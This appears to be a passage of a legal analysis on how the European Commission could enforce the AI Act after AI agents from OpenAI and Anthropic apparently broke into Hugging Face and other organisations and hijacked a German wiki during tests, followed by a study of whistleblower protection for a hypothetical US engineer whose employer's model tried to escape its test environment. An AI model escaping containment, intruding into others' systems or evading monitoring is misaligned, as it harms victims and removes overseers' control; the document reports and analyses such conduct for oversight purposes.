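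Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission may demand documents and test models before it opens proceedings, so opening them would change less than it might seem. Once it has opened a case, however, it must issue a formal decision to close it if it finds no grounds for a fine. If it issues preliminary findings, the company gets at least 21 days to reply and may then see the Commission's file.

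The implementing act also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious harm. A provider would probably challenge such an order in court. The AI Act lets the Commission set out procedures for its fining decisions in an implementing act, but a power to block a model is arguably more than a procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models.

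### Does the AI Act apply to a model in testing?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3 also excludes models used for research before release. A laboratory can therefore argue that an unreleased research model is not a GPAI model and that none of the duties in Chapter V apply to it.

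Some of the lawmakers who wrote the Act share this reading. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market.

The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model is retired.

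Much depends on which models the companies were testing. OpenAI said two models took part in the Hugging Face attack. One was Sol, its flagship at the time. The other, which OpenAI called chiefly responsible, was an unreleased internal research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

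A laboratory that tests a model it already sells in Europe can't easily rely on Article 2(8), because the exemption covers only the period before release. For Sol and Opus 4.7, the Commission mainly has to show that the tests took place after the models went on sale in the EU. Whether the exemption covers tests of Mythos 5 is less clear, since Anthropic released that model only to selected partners.

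The internal models are harder to bring under the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the two are legally the same model. OpenAI could reply that the guidelines don't bind the courts and can't override an exemption in the Act. If the research model came from a separate run, OpenAI has a much stronger argument, at least until it releases that model.

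The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release or use. The reference to development would seem pointless if the Act did not cover testing. But a company can reply, without giving up the exemption, that a mistake during development may cause harm only after the model is on sale. Article 55 therefore helps the Commission most with models already on the market, whose providers must keep assessing the risks of further work on them.

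Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may take this route, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the failure to take precautions, and the attack would be evidence of it. Fault would also be easier to prove, because the Commission only has to show that OpenAI was negligent about the possibility of its agents attacking Hugging Face, not that anyone at the company wanted them to.

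Regnier's argument about effects on the EU market has less support in the text. Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong. Its exception for "testing in real world conditions" doesn't cover an agent that escapes into the real world by accident, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. The qualified effects test from the *Intel* case doesn't support the argument either, because it concerns whether the EU may regulate conduct abroad, while this dispute is about which conduct the AI Act regulates.

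The EU courts could still read the exemption narrowly. It exists to let laboratories experiment freely, and a company has a weaker claim to that freedom once its experiment has entered someone else's network. The argument against a narrow reading is that a company should be able to tell from the law whether it risks a fine. The Commission's case looks good for models already on sale but doubtful for models that never left the laboratory.

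### The duty to report

Whether OpenAI had to report the incidents to any government also depends on the scope of the Act. Fortune reported that no US law required the company to disclose them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events.

Regnier confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed nothing about RubyGems. Whether that broke the law depends on whether the Act covered the test and whether the incident was serious.

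The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover did measurable damage. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but The Next Web points out that neither category clearly covers a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone. OpenAI said in September that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour a model's developers did not intend.

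OpenAI may therefore have reported the wiki takeover without having to. The filing is not a concession that the Act applied. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Does the case need a victim in the EU?

The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's sources. Under Regnier's interpretation, the answer could decide the case, because the Act would apply to a test only if the loss of control affected the internal market.

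The known links to the EU are modest. Hugging Face is an American company, although it has French founders, an office in Paris and many European users. It found no damage to other customers' models or datasets. It isn't public whether any of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure is in the EU. The wiki was in German, but taking over an unused site hardly affects the European market.

Regnier gave no threshold for how large the effect must be. A break-in at one small company in Lyon would harm that company but change little in the wider market. An attack that interrupted Hugging Face's service for a week would affect the market more broadly, because European developers rely on it to obtain models.

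If the Commission bases its case on Article 55 instead, it doesn't need a European victim, because that article concerns possible risks at EU level. An agent that can break into an American company can presumably break into a European one. The companies would object that a few short intrusions fall far below the large-scale harm that "systemic risk" implies. The Commission can reply that its own list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence, as repeated in its press release of 31 July (reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). A victim in the EU would still make the breach look more serious and could increase the fine.

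### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations, the RubyGems incident and the wiki takeover all happened before 2 August 2026. Model providers' duties had applied for up to a year by then, as EUbusiness notes, but the Act expressly delayed Article 101, which covers fines, until that day.

The implementing act gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. This limitation period only sets when a power to punish expires, so it doesn't create a power to impose fines for conduct in July 2026, which nobody could punish at the time.

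OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed. The Court of Justice has applied the principle against retroactive penalties to competition fines, which resemble fines under the AI Act. The Commission could answer that the companies had known since 2024 that fines were coming, so a fine would not surprise them. The companies have the stronger argument, because EU lawmakers chose to give them a year in which breaches carried no fine from the Commission, and a fine for July 2026 would punish a breach from that year.

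The Commission can avoid the problem by concentrating on conduct from 2 August onwards. A risk assessment that was inadequate in July was still inadequate on 2 August unless the company had improved it. Under the implementing act, the five-year period for continuing conduct starts only when that conduct ends. The July attack would then be evidence of a weakness that persisted, and the fine would have to reflect only the period from August onwards.

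The same approach works for late reports. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki takeover for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September, so at least part of any reporting delay probably fell in August. A false or incomplete answer from either company to the October requests would be a new breach, entirely within the period when the Commission can impose fines.

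None of this limits the Commission's power to require better safeguards. The ban on retroactive penalties applies to punishment, and an order to reduce a current risk isn't punishment, even if the evidence for that risk dates from July.

### What the Commission can check from Brussels

Most of the evidence is presumably in the United States, including the records of what the agents did, the test systems, the internal messages and the engineers who wrote them. The Commission can demand copies of documents but can't search the originals, so it may not notice if a company leaves something out.

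Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. The Commission can ask how Anthropic searched and request the runs, but it has to trust that Anthropic kept complete records and handed over all of them. Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, may also have some of the records. Article 91 requests go to providers, so the Commission would have to get Irregular's records through Anthropic or ask Irregular to share them voluntarily.

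| Question | Who holds the evidence | How the Commission could check |
|---|---|---|
| Were there other incidents? | The laboratory | Reports from other victims |
| Did agents enter systems in the EU? | The laboratory and the victims | The victims' own records |
| When did managers find out? | The laboratory | Dates of briefings and incident reports; mostly the laboratory's word |
| Does an internal model come from the same training run as one on sale? | The laboratory | Training records, perhaps a comparison of the models' weights |
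| Do the new safeguards work? | The laboratory | Its own tests of the current model |

The best independent evidence so far has come from Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and from outside researchers, who discovered the wiki takeover. According to The Next Web, neither the AI Office nor OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the takeover. The Commission can compare what OpenAI says about Hugging Face with Hugging Face's account, but it has no similar account of a break-in that the victim never noticed.

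To test a model, the Commission can use the implementing act to request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is testing. With that much access, the AI Office could see whether a current model still tries to leave a test environment, but not what an earlier model did in July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say that it has shut down the model in question and now uses another.

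The Commission's planned test environments would make it less dependent on what providers say, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is discussing the environments with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs to access unreleased models. A US export order like the one in June could still prevent either company from granting that access.

Interviews with engineers in San Francisco would help the Commission, but it can't require them in a case about a model. The Associated Press reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*), but Mondaq explains that this power, like the power to inspect, belongs to the rules on AI systems.

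In early September the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). The DSA includes powers to inspect and interview, but the Commission could use them only to enforce the duties of a search service. It could not use them to investigate an internal cybersecurity test, which isn't part of that service.

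A laboratory has a reason to answer an inquiry honestly. The maximum fine for a misleading answer is the same as for breaking Article 55, so a laboratory that hides a breach could be fined for both the breach and the answer. This deters only a company that expects someone to find out, and the person most likely to notice that a reply omits a log is an employee who has seen the log.

### How many people work on this?

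Reports of the AI Office's size vary. In June Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández). In July The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. At the end of July the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people. In the autumn The New Indian Express put the Office's total staff at around 125.

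The figures of 36 and "over 40" probably describe the same unit, counted at different times or with different rules about who belongs to it. Both are already included in the total. The 38 extra people are harder to account for, because an office of 140 would have grown to nearly 180 by the autumn if they had all joined. The 38 may be posts that the Commission had announced but not yet filled. The figure of 125 may leave out officials on loan from national governments, or some staff may have left. Virkkunen's numbers are the best documented, since she gave them in a written answer to Parliament.

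About 40 people are available for the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have other providers to supervise. If all of them did nothing except read Anthropic's 140,000 test runs, at ten runs each per day, they would need 350 working days. In practice, they would read a sample or search the records with software.

The Scientific Panel could help, because the implementing act lets the Commission appoint panel members directly as outside evaluators, without the usual call for applications. The Commission must consider whether they are independent of the provider, including any contracts with it in the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people who know most about testing models. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, heads Apollo Research, which has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

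Even with more staff, the Commission might not want a confrontation. An unnamed EU official told The New Indian Express that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on US technology. Others want the Commission to act quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said before enforcement began that its first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the Commission opens proceedings in January, it will do so just within that period.

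### The maximum fine for OpenAI

The maximum fine for OpenAI is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. In competition law, "preceding" normally means the year before the decision. On that reading, the maximum would be based on 2025 turnover for a fine imposed in December 2026, and on 2026 turnover for a fine imposed in 2027.

Turnover is a company's revenue over the year. OpenAI's best-known figures are run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by 12. Because OpenAI is growing quickly, its run rate at the end of a year is far higher than its revenue for that year. Its finance chief put the run rate at over $20 billion for 2025, while press reports put revenue for the year at about $13 billion.

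OpenAI has no full-year revenue figure for 2026 yet, but the reported run rates allow a rough estimate. The rate passed $40 billion by mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. If revenue rose steadily between those dates and then levelled off, OpenAI would book about $43 billion in 2026. If the Axios figure is wrong and the rate stayed at $40 billion from August, the total would be about $34 billion.

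| Basis | Amount | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, 2025 | About $13 billion | About $390 million |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Over $600 million |
| Booked revenue, 2026 (estimate) | $34–43 billion | $1.0–1.3 billion |
| Run rate, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | About $2.1 billion |

Only booked revenue counts under Article 101. Applying 3% to the September run rate would overstate the maximum fine for a 2027 decision by at least $800 million.

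The Commission may not decide that soon. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act came 13 to 28 months after it opened the investigations. At that speed, proceedings opened in January 2027 would end between February 2028 and May 2029, and the maximum fine would depend on OpenAI's turnover in 2027 or 2028. If turnover keeps growing, the maximum fine will rise with each year of delay.

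The actual fine would probably be much lower. The DMA fines on Apple and Meta were each about 0.13% of annual turnover, and Google's two fines together were about 0.25%. At the lower rate, a fine based on OpenAI's estimated 2026 revenue would be roughly $50 million, or about 11 hours of revenue.

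## A US employee reports to the AI Office: the channel and the missing protection

Most of the employees who could tell the AI Office that a laboratory's answer is incomplete live in the United States, where EU law gives them little protection.

Imagine a safety engineer in San Francisco who tests whether her employer's main model, which is sold in Europe, tries to break out of its test environment. In October the AI Office asked for the results, and the company reported four attempts in 1,000 runs. The engineer knows this figure is out of date because she ran the test another 1,000 times after a summer update, and the model tried to escape in 130 of them. The company left out her newer results, and she has seen a message in which a manager told colleagues to send only the older numbers.

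She may be wrong about the reason. Perhaps the company's lawyers thought the AI Office had asked only about the earlier version. But if she is right, the company has misled the Commission, which can fine it for that alone. She wants to tell the AI Office without losing her job or ending up in court.

### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models may use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's published answers, which list current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members as eligible.

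People outside the EU, including an employee in California, can use the AI Office's whistleblowing tool, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies. It isn't a neutral reviewer, because it gave the Commission some advice on the tool's policies.

The engineer can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. She then gets access to an encrypted inbox, where she can answer the AI Office's questions anonymously. The AI Office's two other channels, one for complaints about AI systems and one for firms that build on a model, require people to identify themselves, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

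The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should report back on what it has done, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). AIWI adds that only three staff members receive the reports and they need a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

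The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many came from outside the EU, or whether any led to a request for information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether laboratory employees trust the tool.

A bare tip that "some tests are missing" would be hard to act on. Through the inbox, the engineer can tell the AI Office when the tests took place and where the company keeps the records. The AI Office could then demand those records under Article 91.

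The wording of that demand could expose her. If only five people worked on the summer series and the AI Office asks for it by date, the company will know that one of the five has talked. A demand for every escape test since January would protect her better, but it would also make it easier for the company to overlook the same series again. Encryption can't solve this problem or hide what she does on her employer's network, which probably records who opens each file.

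The Commission has exposed an informant before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about Roche's breaches of competition law in the vitamin trade. Officials later gave Roche's subsidiaries copies from which the company could identify him. The Swiss police arrested Adams when he next entered the country, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses. It blamed Adams for the rest, partly because he had not warned officials that the documents could give him away.

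Like the engineer, Adams worked outside the EU, in a country whose law did not accept the Commission as a legitimate recipient of his disclosures. EU law eventually gave him a claim for damages against the Commission, but it couldn't keep him out of a Swiss prison. The engineer would have a similar claim if the AI Office carelessly revealed her name.

### What EU law has added since August 2026

When the tool opened, the Commission warned that the law did not yet protect people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. That changed on 2 August 2026, when Article 87 of the Act brought such reports under the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019.

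The Directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, pay cuts and harassment. Koivula and Koch explain that the employer must prove that any such step had nothing to do with the report. An employee who wins can get her job and lost pay back. She is protected even if she was wrong about the breach, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true when she reported it.

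Suppose the engineer has a colleague in Dublin who works for the company's Irish subsidiary under an Irish contract and has seen the same message. The Directive protects reports to EU institutions in the same way as reports to national authorities, so the colleague can go straight to the AI Office. She doesn't violate her confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the company's breach, and the same rule covers trade secrets. If the company dismisses her, Irish law allows compensation of up to five years' pay, and a court can order the company to keep paying her until the case is decided.

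The colleague's position still has some weak points. The Directive works through national laws, and the Commission found in 2024 that several countries had not implemented it properly. Koivula and Koch also point out that it's unclear whether the law protects a report about risks that arise only from using a model inside the company. A report about a misleading answer concerning a model on sale in Europe should avoid that problem. The AI Office's tool also accepts reports about dangers that may not break any law, and the Directive may not cover those reports.

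The engineer in San Francisco has none of this protection. According to Koivula and Koch, protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on the employee's nationality. The Directive covers an American employed in Dublin but not a French citizen with a Californian contract. It would also cover an engineer whom the Irish subsidiary had posted to San Francisco under an Irish contract.

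If the company dismissed the engineer, she would struggle even to start a case in Europe. EU rules let an employee sue a non-EU employer in the member state where she habitually works, but she works in California, so a Dublin court would probably find that it lacked jurisdiction over her dismissal. The place where she habitually works also normally determines which country's employment law applies.

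Winning in an Irish court would not help her much either. The court cannot make a company in San Francisco reinstate her, and California's statute on foreign judgments covers only those for money. A Californian court could in principle enforce an award of compensation because, unlike a Commission fine, it isn't a penalty. But it would first question whether an Irish court had jurisdiction over a dispute between a Californian employee and her Californian employer.

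The Commission can't fine a provider for retaliation as such, but it has some indirect influence over companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Under that chapter, one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company doesn't retaliate against staff who give authorities information about systemic risks. The chapter makes no exception for staff outside Europe. The Commission could therefore treat the engineer's dismissal as evidence that her employer wasn't following the Code. That possibility might make the company hesitate to dismiss her, but it would not get her job back.

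### California law

Most Californian employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The engineer therefore needs a statute that protects her particular report. If she loses her job, she could also lose her unvested shares and, if she holds an H-1B work visa, the right to stay in the country. She would normally have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave.

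The whistleblower rules in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. They protect a "covered employee", whom FindLaw defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer who tests whether a model can escape should qualify, but a salesperson who came across the same information would not.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The text published by FindLaw mentions no foreign regulator. If the engineer writes only to the AI Office, SB 53 does not protect her.

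She may be better protected if she reports the same facts to the Attorney General. SB 53 protects a report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model evading its developer's control. A rate of 130 escape attempts in 1,000 runs is worrying, but the company would reply that none of the attempts came close to causing harm on that scale.

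SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's transparency rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. The rule does not specify who must receive the statement. A company that prepared a misleading answer in San Francisco and sent it to Brussels may therefore have broken California law, and the engineer could report it in California.

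The company would have two good replies. The rule doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, and not every escape test is about catastrophic risk. The engineer's case would be stronger if the company had also used the old figures in the transparency report that SB 53 requires for a new or substantially modified model. Her complaint would then be about a false statement to the Californian public, and it wouldn't depend on whether SB 53 covers letters to the AI Office.

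If SB 53 covers her, its protection is strong. She only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

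The Attorney General must also start publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries would give employees some evidence of whether the Californian channel works, and the AI Office's tool does not yet offer anything similar.

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, seems more likely to protect an employee who reports to the AI Office. It covers disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency", and Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* shows no requirement that the agency be American. Nobody seems to have asked a California court whether a European regulator counts.

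Under section 1102.5, the information she reports must reveal a breach of state or federal law, or of a local, state or federal rule, and the AI Act is none of these. She would have to argue that her report also revealed a breach of SB 53. A judge could accept that argument on a literal reading of the section, but could equally conclude that California wrote the section to help its own authorities enforce American law and never meant the AI Office to receive such reports.

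Section 1102.5 also lets employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that SB 53's whistleblower rules don't contain. If the engineer sent her full test records to the AI Office, the company would rely on this exception. If she gets past these obstacles, the law presumes retaliation when the employer punishes her within 90 days of the report. Shouse Law Group puts the fine at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a negligible sum for a large laboratory. Compensation for her lost salary and shares could be much more.

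### Federal law

Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, a person isn't liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to "a Federal, State, or local government official" or an attorney, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (Government Publishing Office, *Exceptions to prohibitions*). The immunity also covers court filings made under seal.

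An official in Brussels is not a federal, state or local official in the American sense. A lawyer for the engineer might argue that France is a "state", but the argument would probably fail because the same section refers to "the United States, a State, or a political subdivision of a State", where "State" plainly means a US state such as California.

The engineer can still show everything to an American lawyer. The statute refers to a "violation of law" without specifying American law, so it should cover a conversation about whether her employer has broken the AI Act. In 2018 a Pennsylvania federal court applied the immunity to a dismissed manager who had passed trade secrets to her attorney, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. The manager had disclosed them under a court order, which made her case easier. In 2016 a Massachusetts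 court let an insurer's claim go ahead against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because the court didn't yet have enough evidence of what he meant to do with them.

Her lawyer can't simply forward the file to Brussels, because section 1833(b) doesn't cover that second disclosure. The immunity also applies only to claims under trade-secret law, so the company could still sue her for breach of contract.

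Securities law might help if the company has misled its investors as well as the AI Office. For example, it may have told investors that neither its own tests nor independent ones had found serious control problems, or said nothing about a possible AI Act fine. The engineer could report that to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. AIWI notes that an employee doesn't automatically lose her SEC protection by reporting to the AI Office.

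She would have to write to the SEC before the company dismisses her. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC itself. An employee who wins under that law gets her job back and twice her lost pay. SEC rules also forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about possible violations, and the SEC has applied this to private companies. None of these rules covers a report to a foreign regulator. (The SEC has the reverse problem when people abroad send it tips.)

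Employees of listed companies have a second protection, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports about fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The Act helps employees of Alphabet and Meta, but it generally doesn't cover those at a laboratory that has never sold shares to the public.

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill written for people like the engineer. It would cover violations of law and, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer could use the second category without showing a risk to 50 lives.

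The bill would not protect employees for reporting to the AI Office either. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it would protect people who go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, with reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates. Twenty-two groups wrote to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it was still before the Senate's health, education and labour committee in the summer of 2026 and does not appear to have moved since. It lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

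### What the company could sue her for

A company that discovers the report may sue the engineer as well as dismiss her. A lawsuit can harm her even if the company loses, because she has to pay a lawyer long before the case ends.

The simplest claim is breach of contract. Laboratories require their staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which may cover test results, internal messages and unreleased models. Senator Grassley, who introduced the federal bill, wrote to OpenAI in 2024 because he was concerned that its agreements discouraged whistleblowing. OpenAI had already dropped terms under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

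SB 53 bars a company from using such a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but it has no equivalent rule for the AI Office. The engineer could argue that a court should not enforce a contract that hides a breach of the law. In 2017 a federal court in California allowed a similar defence from a bank's former auditor, who had taken documents and reported the bank to federal regulators. The court weighed the public interest in his report against the bank's interest in its files. With a foreign regulator, the company would argue that California has no public interest in helping the EU fine a Californian company, and the engineer could reply that Californians use the same model.

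The company could also sue under trade-secret law. Test results are arguably trade secrets, since a competitor would like to know which tests a model fails and how the laboratory runs them. Without the federal immunity, the engineer would have to argue that the AI Office is not a competitor and keeps the material confidential. That argument should reduce any damages, but it doesn't make the disclosure lawful.

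Koivula and Koch suggest that people who need to preserve evidence photograph the screen with a personal device, because the employer might detect a screenshot. Their advice is for people whom the Directive protects. If an employee in San Francisco followed it, the photographs could become the company's best evidence that she took its secrets.

Criminal prosecution looks unlikely, but a careful lawyer would mention the risk. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who passes on a trade secret without permission faces up to 15 years in prison if she intends or knows that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors would have to show that the EU's regulator counts as such a government or body, and that it "benefits" from learning about a breach of its own rules. Congress passed the law with foreign spies in mind, and there is no known case of such a prosecution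 against someone who reported to a European regulator. The Trump administration's anger at EU fines makes one harder to rule out.

### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company can sometimes stop a former employee from speaking without using trade-secret law or going to court. Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until 2017. Her severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Meta's leaders of misconduct and of working with the Chinese authorities on censorship tools. Meta called the book false.

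The agreement sent disputes to private arbitration. Within about a day of publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks about Meta. He did so because she had probably broken her promise, without deciding whether her accusations were true. The order didn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

Members of the US Congress, the British Parliament and the European Parliament wanted to question Wynn-Williams. Her lawyers said the order stopped her from speaking to them and asked the arbitrator to let her do so. She testified before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. In September a British member of Parliament, Louise Haigh, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta said she had signed the agreement voluntarily and that it had not made her pay anything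 so far.

Congress had ways to help a witness that the foreign parliaments lacked. It can compel testimony in the United States, and obstructing its inquiries is a federal crime. The European Parliament could invite Wynn-Williams to speak but had no power over an American arbitration.

The engineer's case differs because she would report in confidence, so the company may never find out, and because she is still an employee and hasn't signed a severance agreement. But if her employment contract sends disputes to arbitration and the company identifies her, it could seek an emergency order barring her from sending the AI Office anything more. She would then have to stop answering questions in the encrypted inbox. The AI Office is not a party to her contract, so it might not learn why she had stopped replying.

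Her employer could also enforce an award of damages against her abroad. Under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitral awards, with exceptions for matters such as public policy. A company might therefore collect damages from a whistleblower who had moved to Europe more easily than the Commission could collect a fine in California. The colleague in Dublin has a better defence, because under the Directive an employee can't give up her protection through an arbitration clause signed in advance.

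### Could the report break export law?

The engineer would be sending information from the United States to Belgium, so American export rules may apply. These rules cover anyone who sends controlled technology or software abroad, including an individual attaching a file to a web form.

Most of what she knows isn't subject to US export controls. The number of escape attempts, the dates of the tests and the manager's message contain no instructions for building anything. The transcripts are riskier, because the model may have written working attack code while trying to get out, and the controls cover some hacking tools and the technology behind them. A broad exception allows many exports of these items to friendly countries, including Belgium, so sending even the transcripts would often be lawful. She would need a specialist to tell her whether she could lawfully send hers.

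The answer could change if the government had issued a special order for the model, as it did for Anthropic's model in June 2026. Such an order goes to the company, but an employee who knows about it and still sends controlled material takes a serious risk. Transcripts from tests on biological or nuclear weapons would be riskier to send than code from an escape test, and much harsher laws would apply to classified material.

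Even an accidental breach of export law can bring civil penalties of more than $300,000 per violation. Cleary Gottlieb notes that two bills from 2025 would create a programme to reward people who report breaches of export law. If either passed, a colleague who found out about the engineer's attachment might have a financial reason to report her.

She can avoid most of this by sending no files. She can briefly describe the missing series, giving its date, the number of runs and where the company stores the results. That is enough for the AI Office to demand the records itself. The company would then have to decide which parts need an export licence. Her description might still reveal a trade secret or break her contract, but it would reveal much less than the records would.

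### The routes open to her

The engineer's safest first step is to see an American lawyer, with whom she can discuss all the evidence. AIWI offers to connect employees with lawyers who work for free. She could then report the misleading figures to California's Attorney General, and to the SEC if they also misled investors, before writing to the AI Office. If the company dismissed her afterwards, she could point to a report that American law protects.

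This order of events doesn't fully protect her. The company could say it dismissed her for sending confidential information to a foreign government, and that this was a legitimate reason unrelated to her report to the Attorney General. A court would have to decide whether the two reports can be separated when they contain the same facts. If she tells only American authorities, she avoids that argument, but the AI Office may never receive her information.

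| Route | What she can report | Protection from retaliation | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Any suspected violation of law | No specific protection, but the conversation is confidential | Federal immunity |
| Manager or internal channel | Catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | SB 53, if the recipient is a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Little risk, since nothing leaves the company |
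| California's Attorney General | Catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | SB 53: court orders against retaliation, a heavy burden of proof on the company, legal fees | Federal immunity |
| SEC | A breach of securities law, such as misleading investors | Dodd-Frank Act: reinstatement and double back pay | Federal immunity |
| Member of Congress | Any concern | Sarbanes-Oxley Act for fraud at listed companies; the federal AI bill would add more | Probably federal immunity |
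| AI Office | A breach of the AI Act | The AI Office's promise of confidentiality; section 1102.5 possibly, but untested | No clear immunity |
| AI Office, for the colleague in Dublin | A breach of the AI Act | Irish law under the EU Directive: compensation, interim pay, burden of proof on the company | Protected if necessary to reveal the breach |

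## How authorities already share confidential evidence in securities, competition and consumer law

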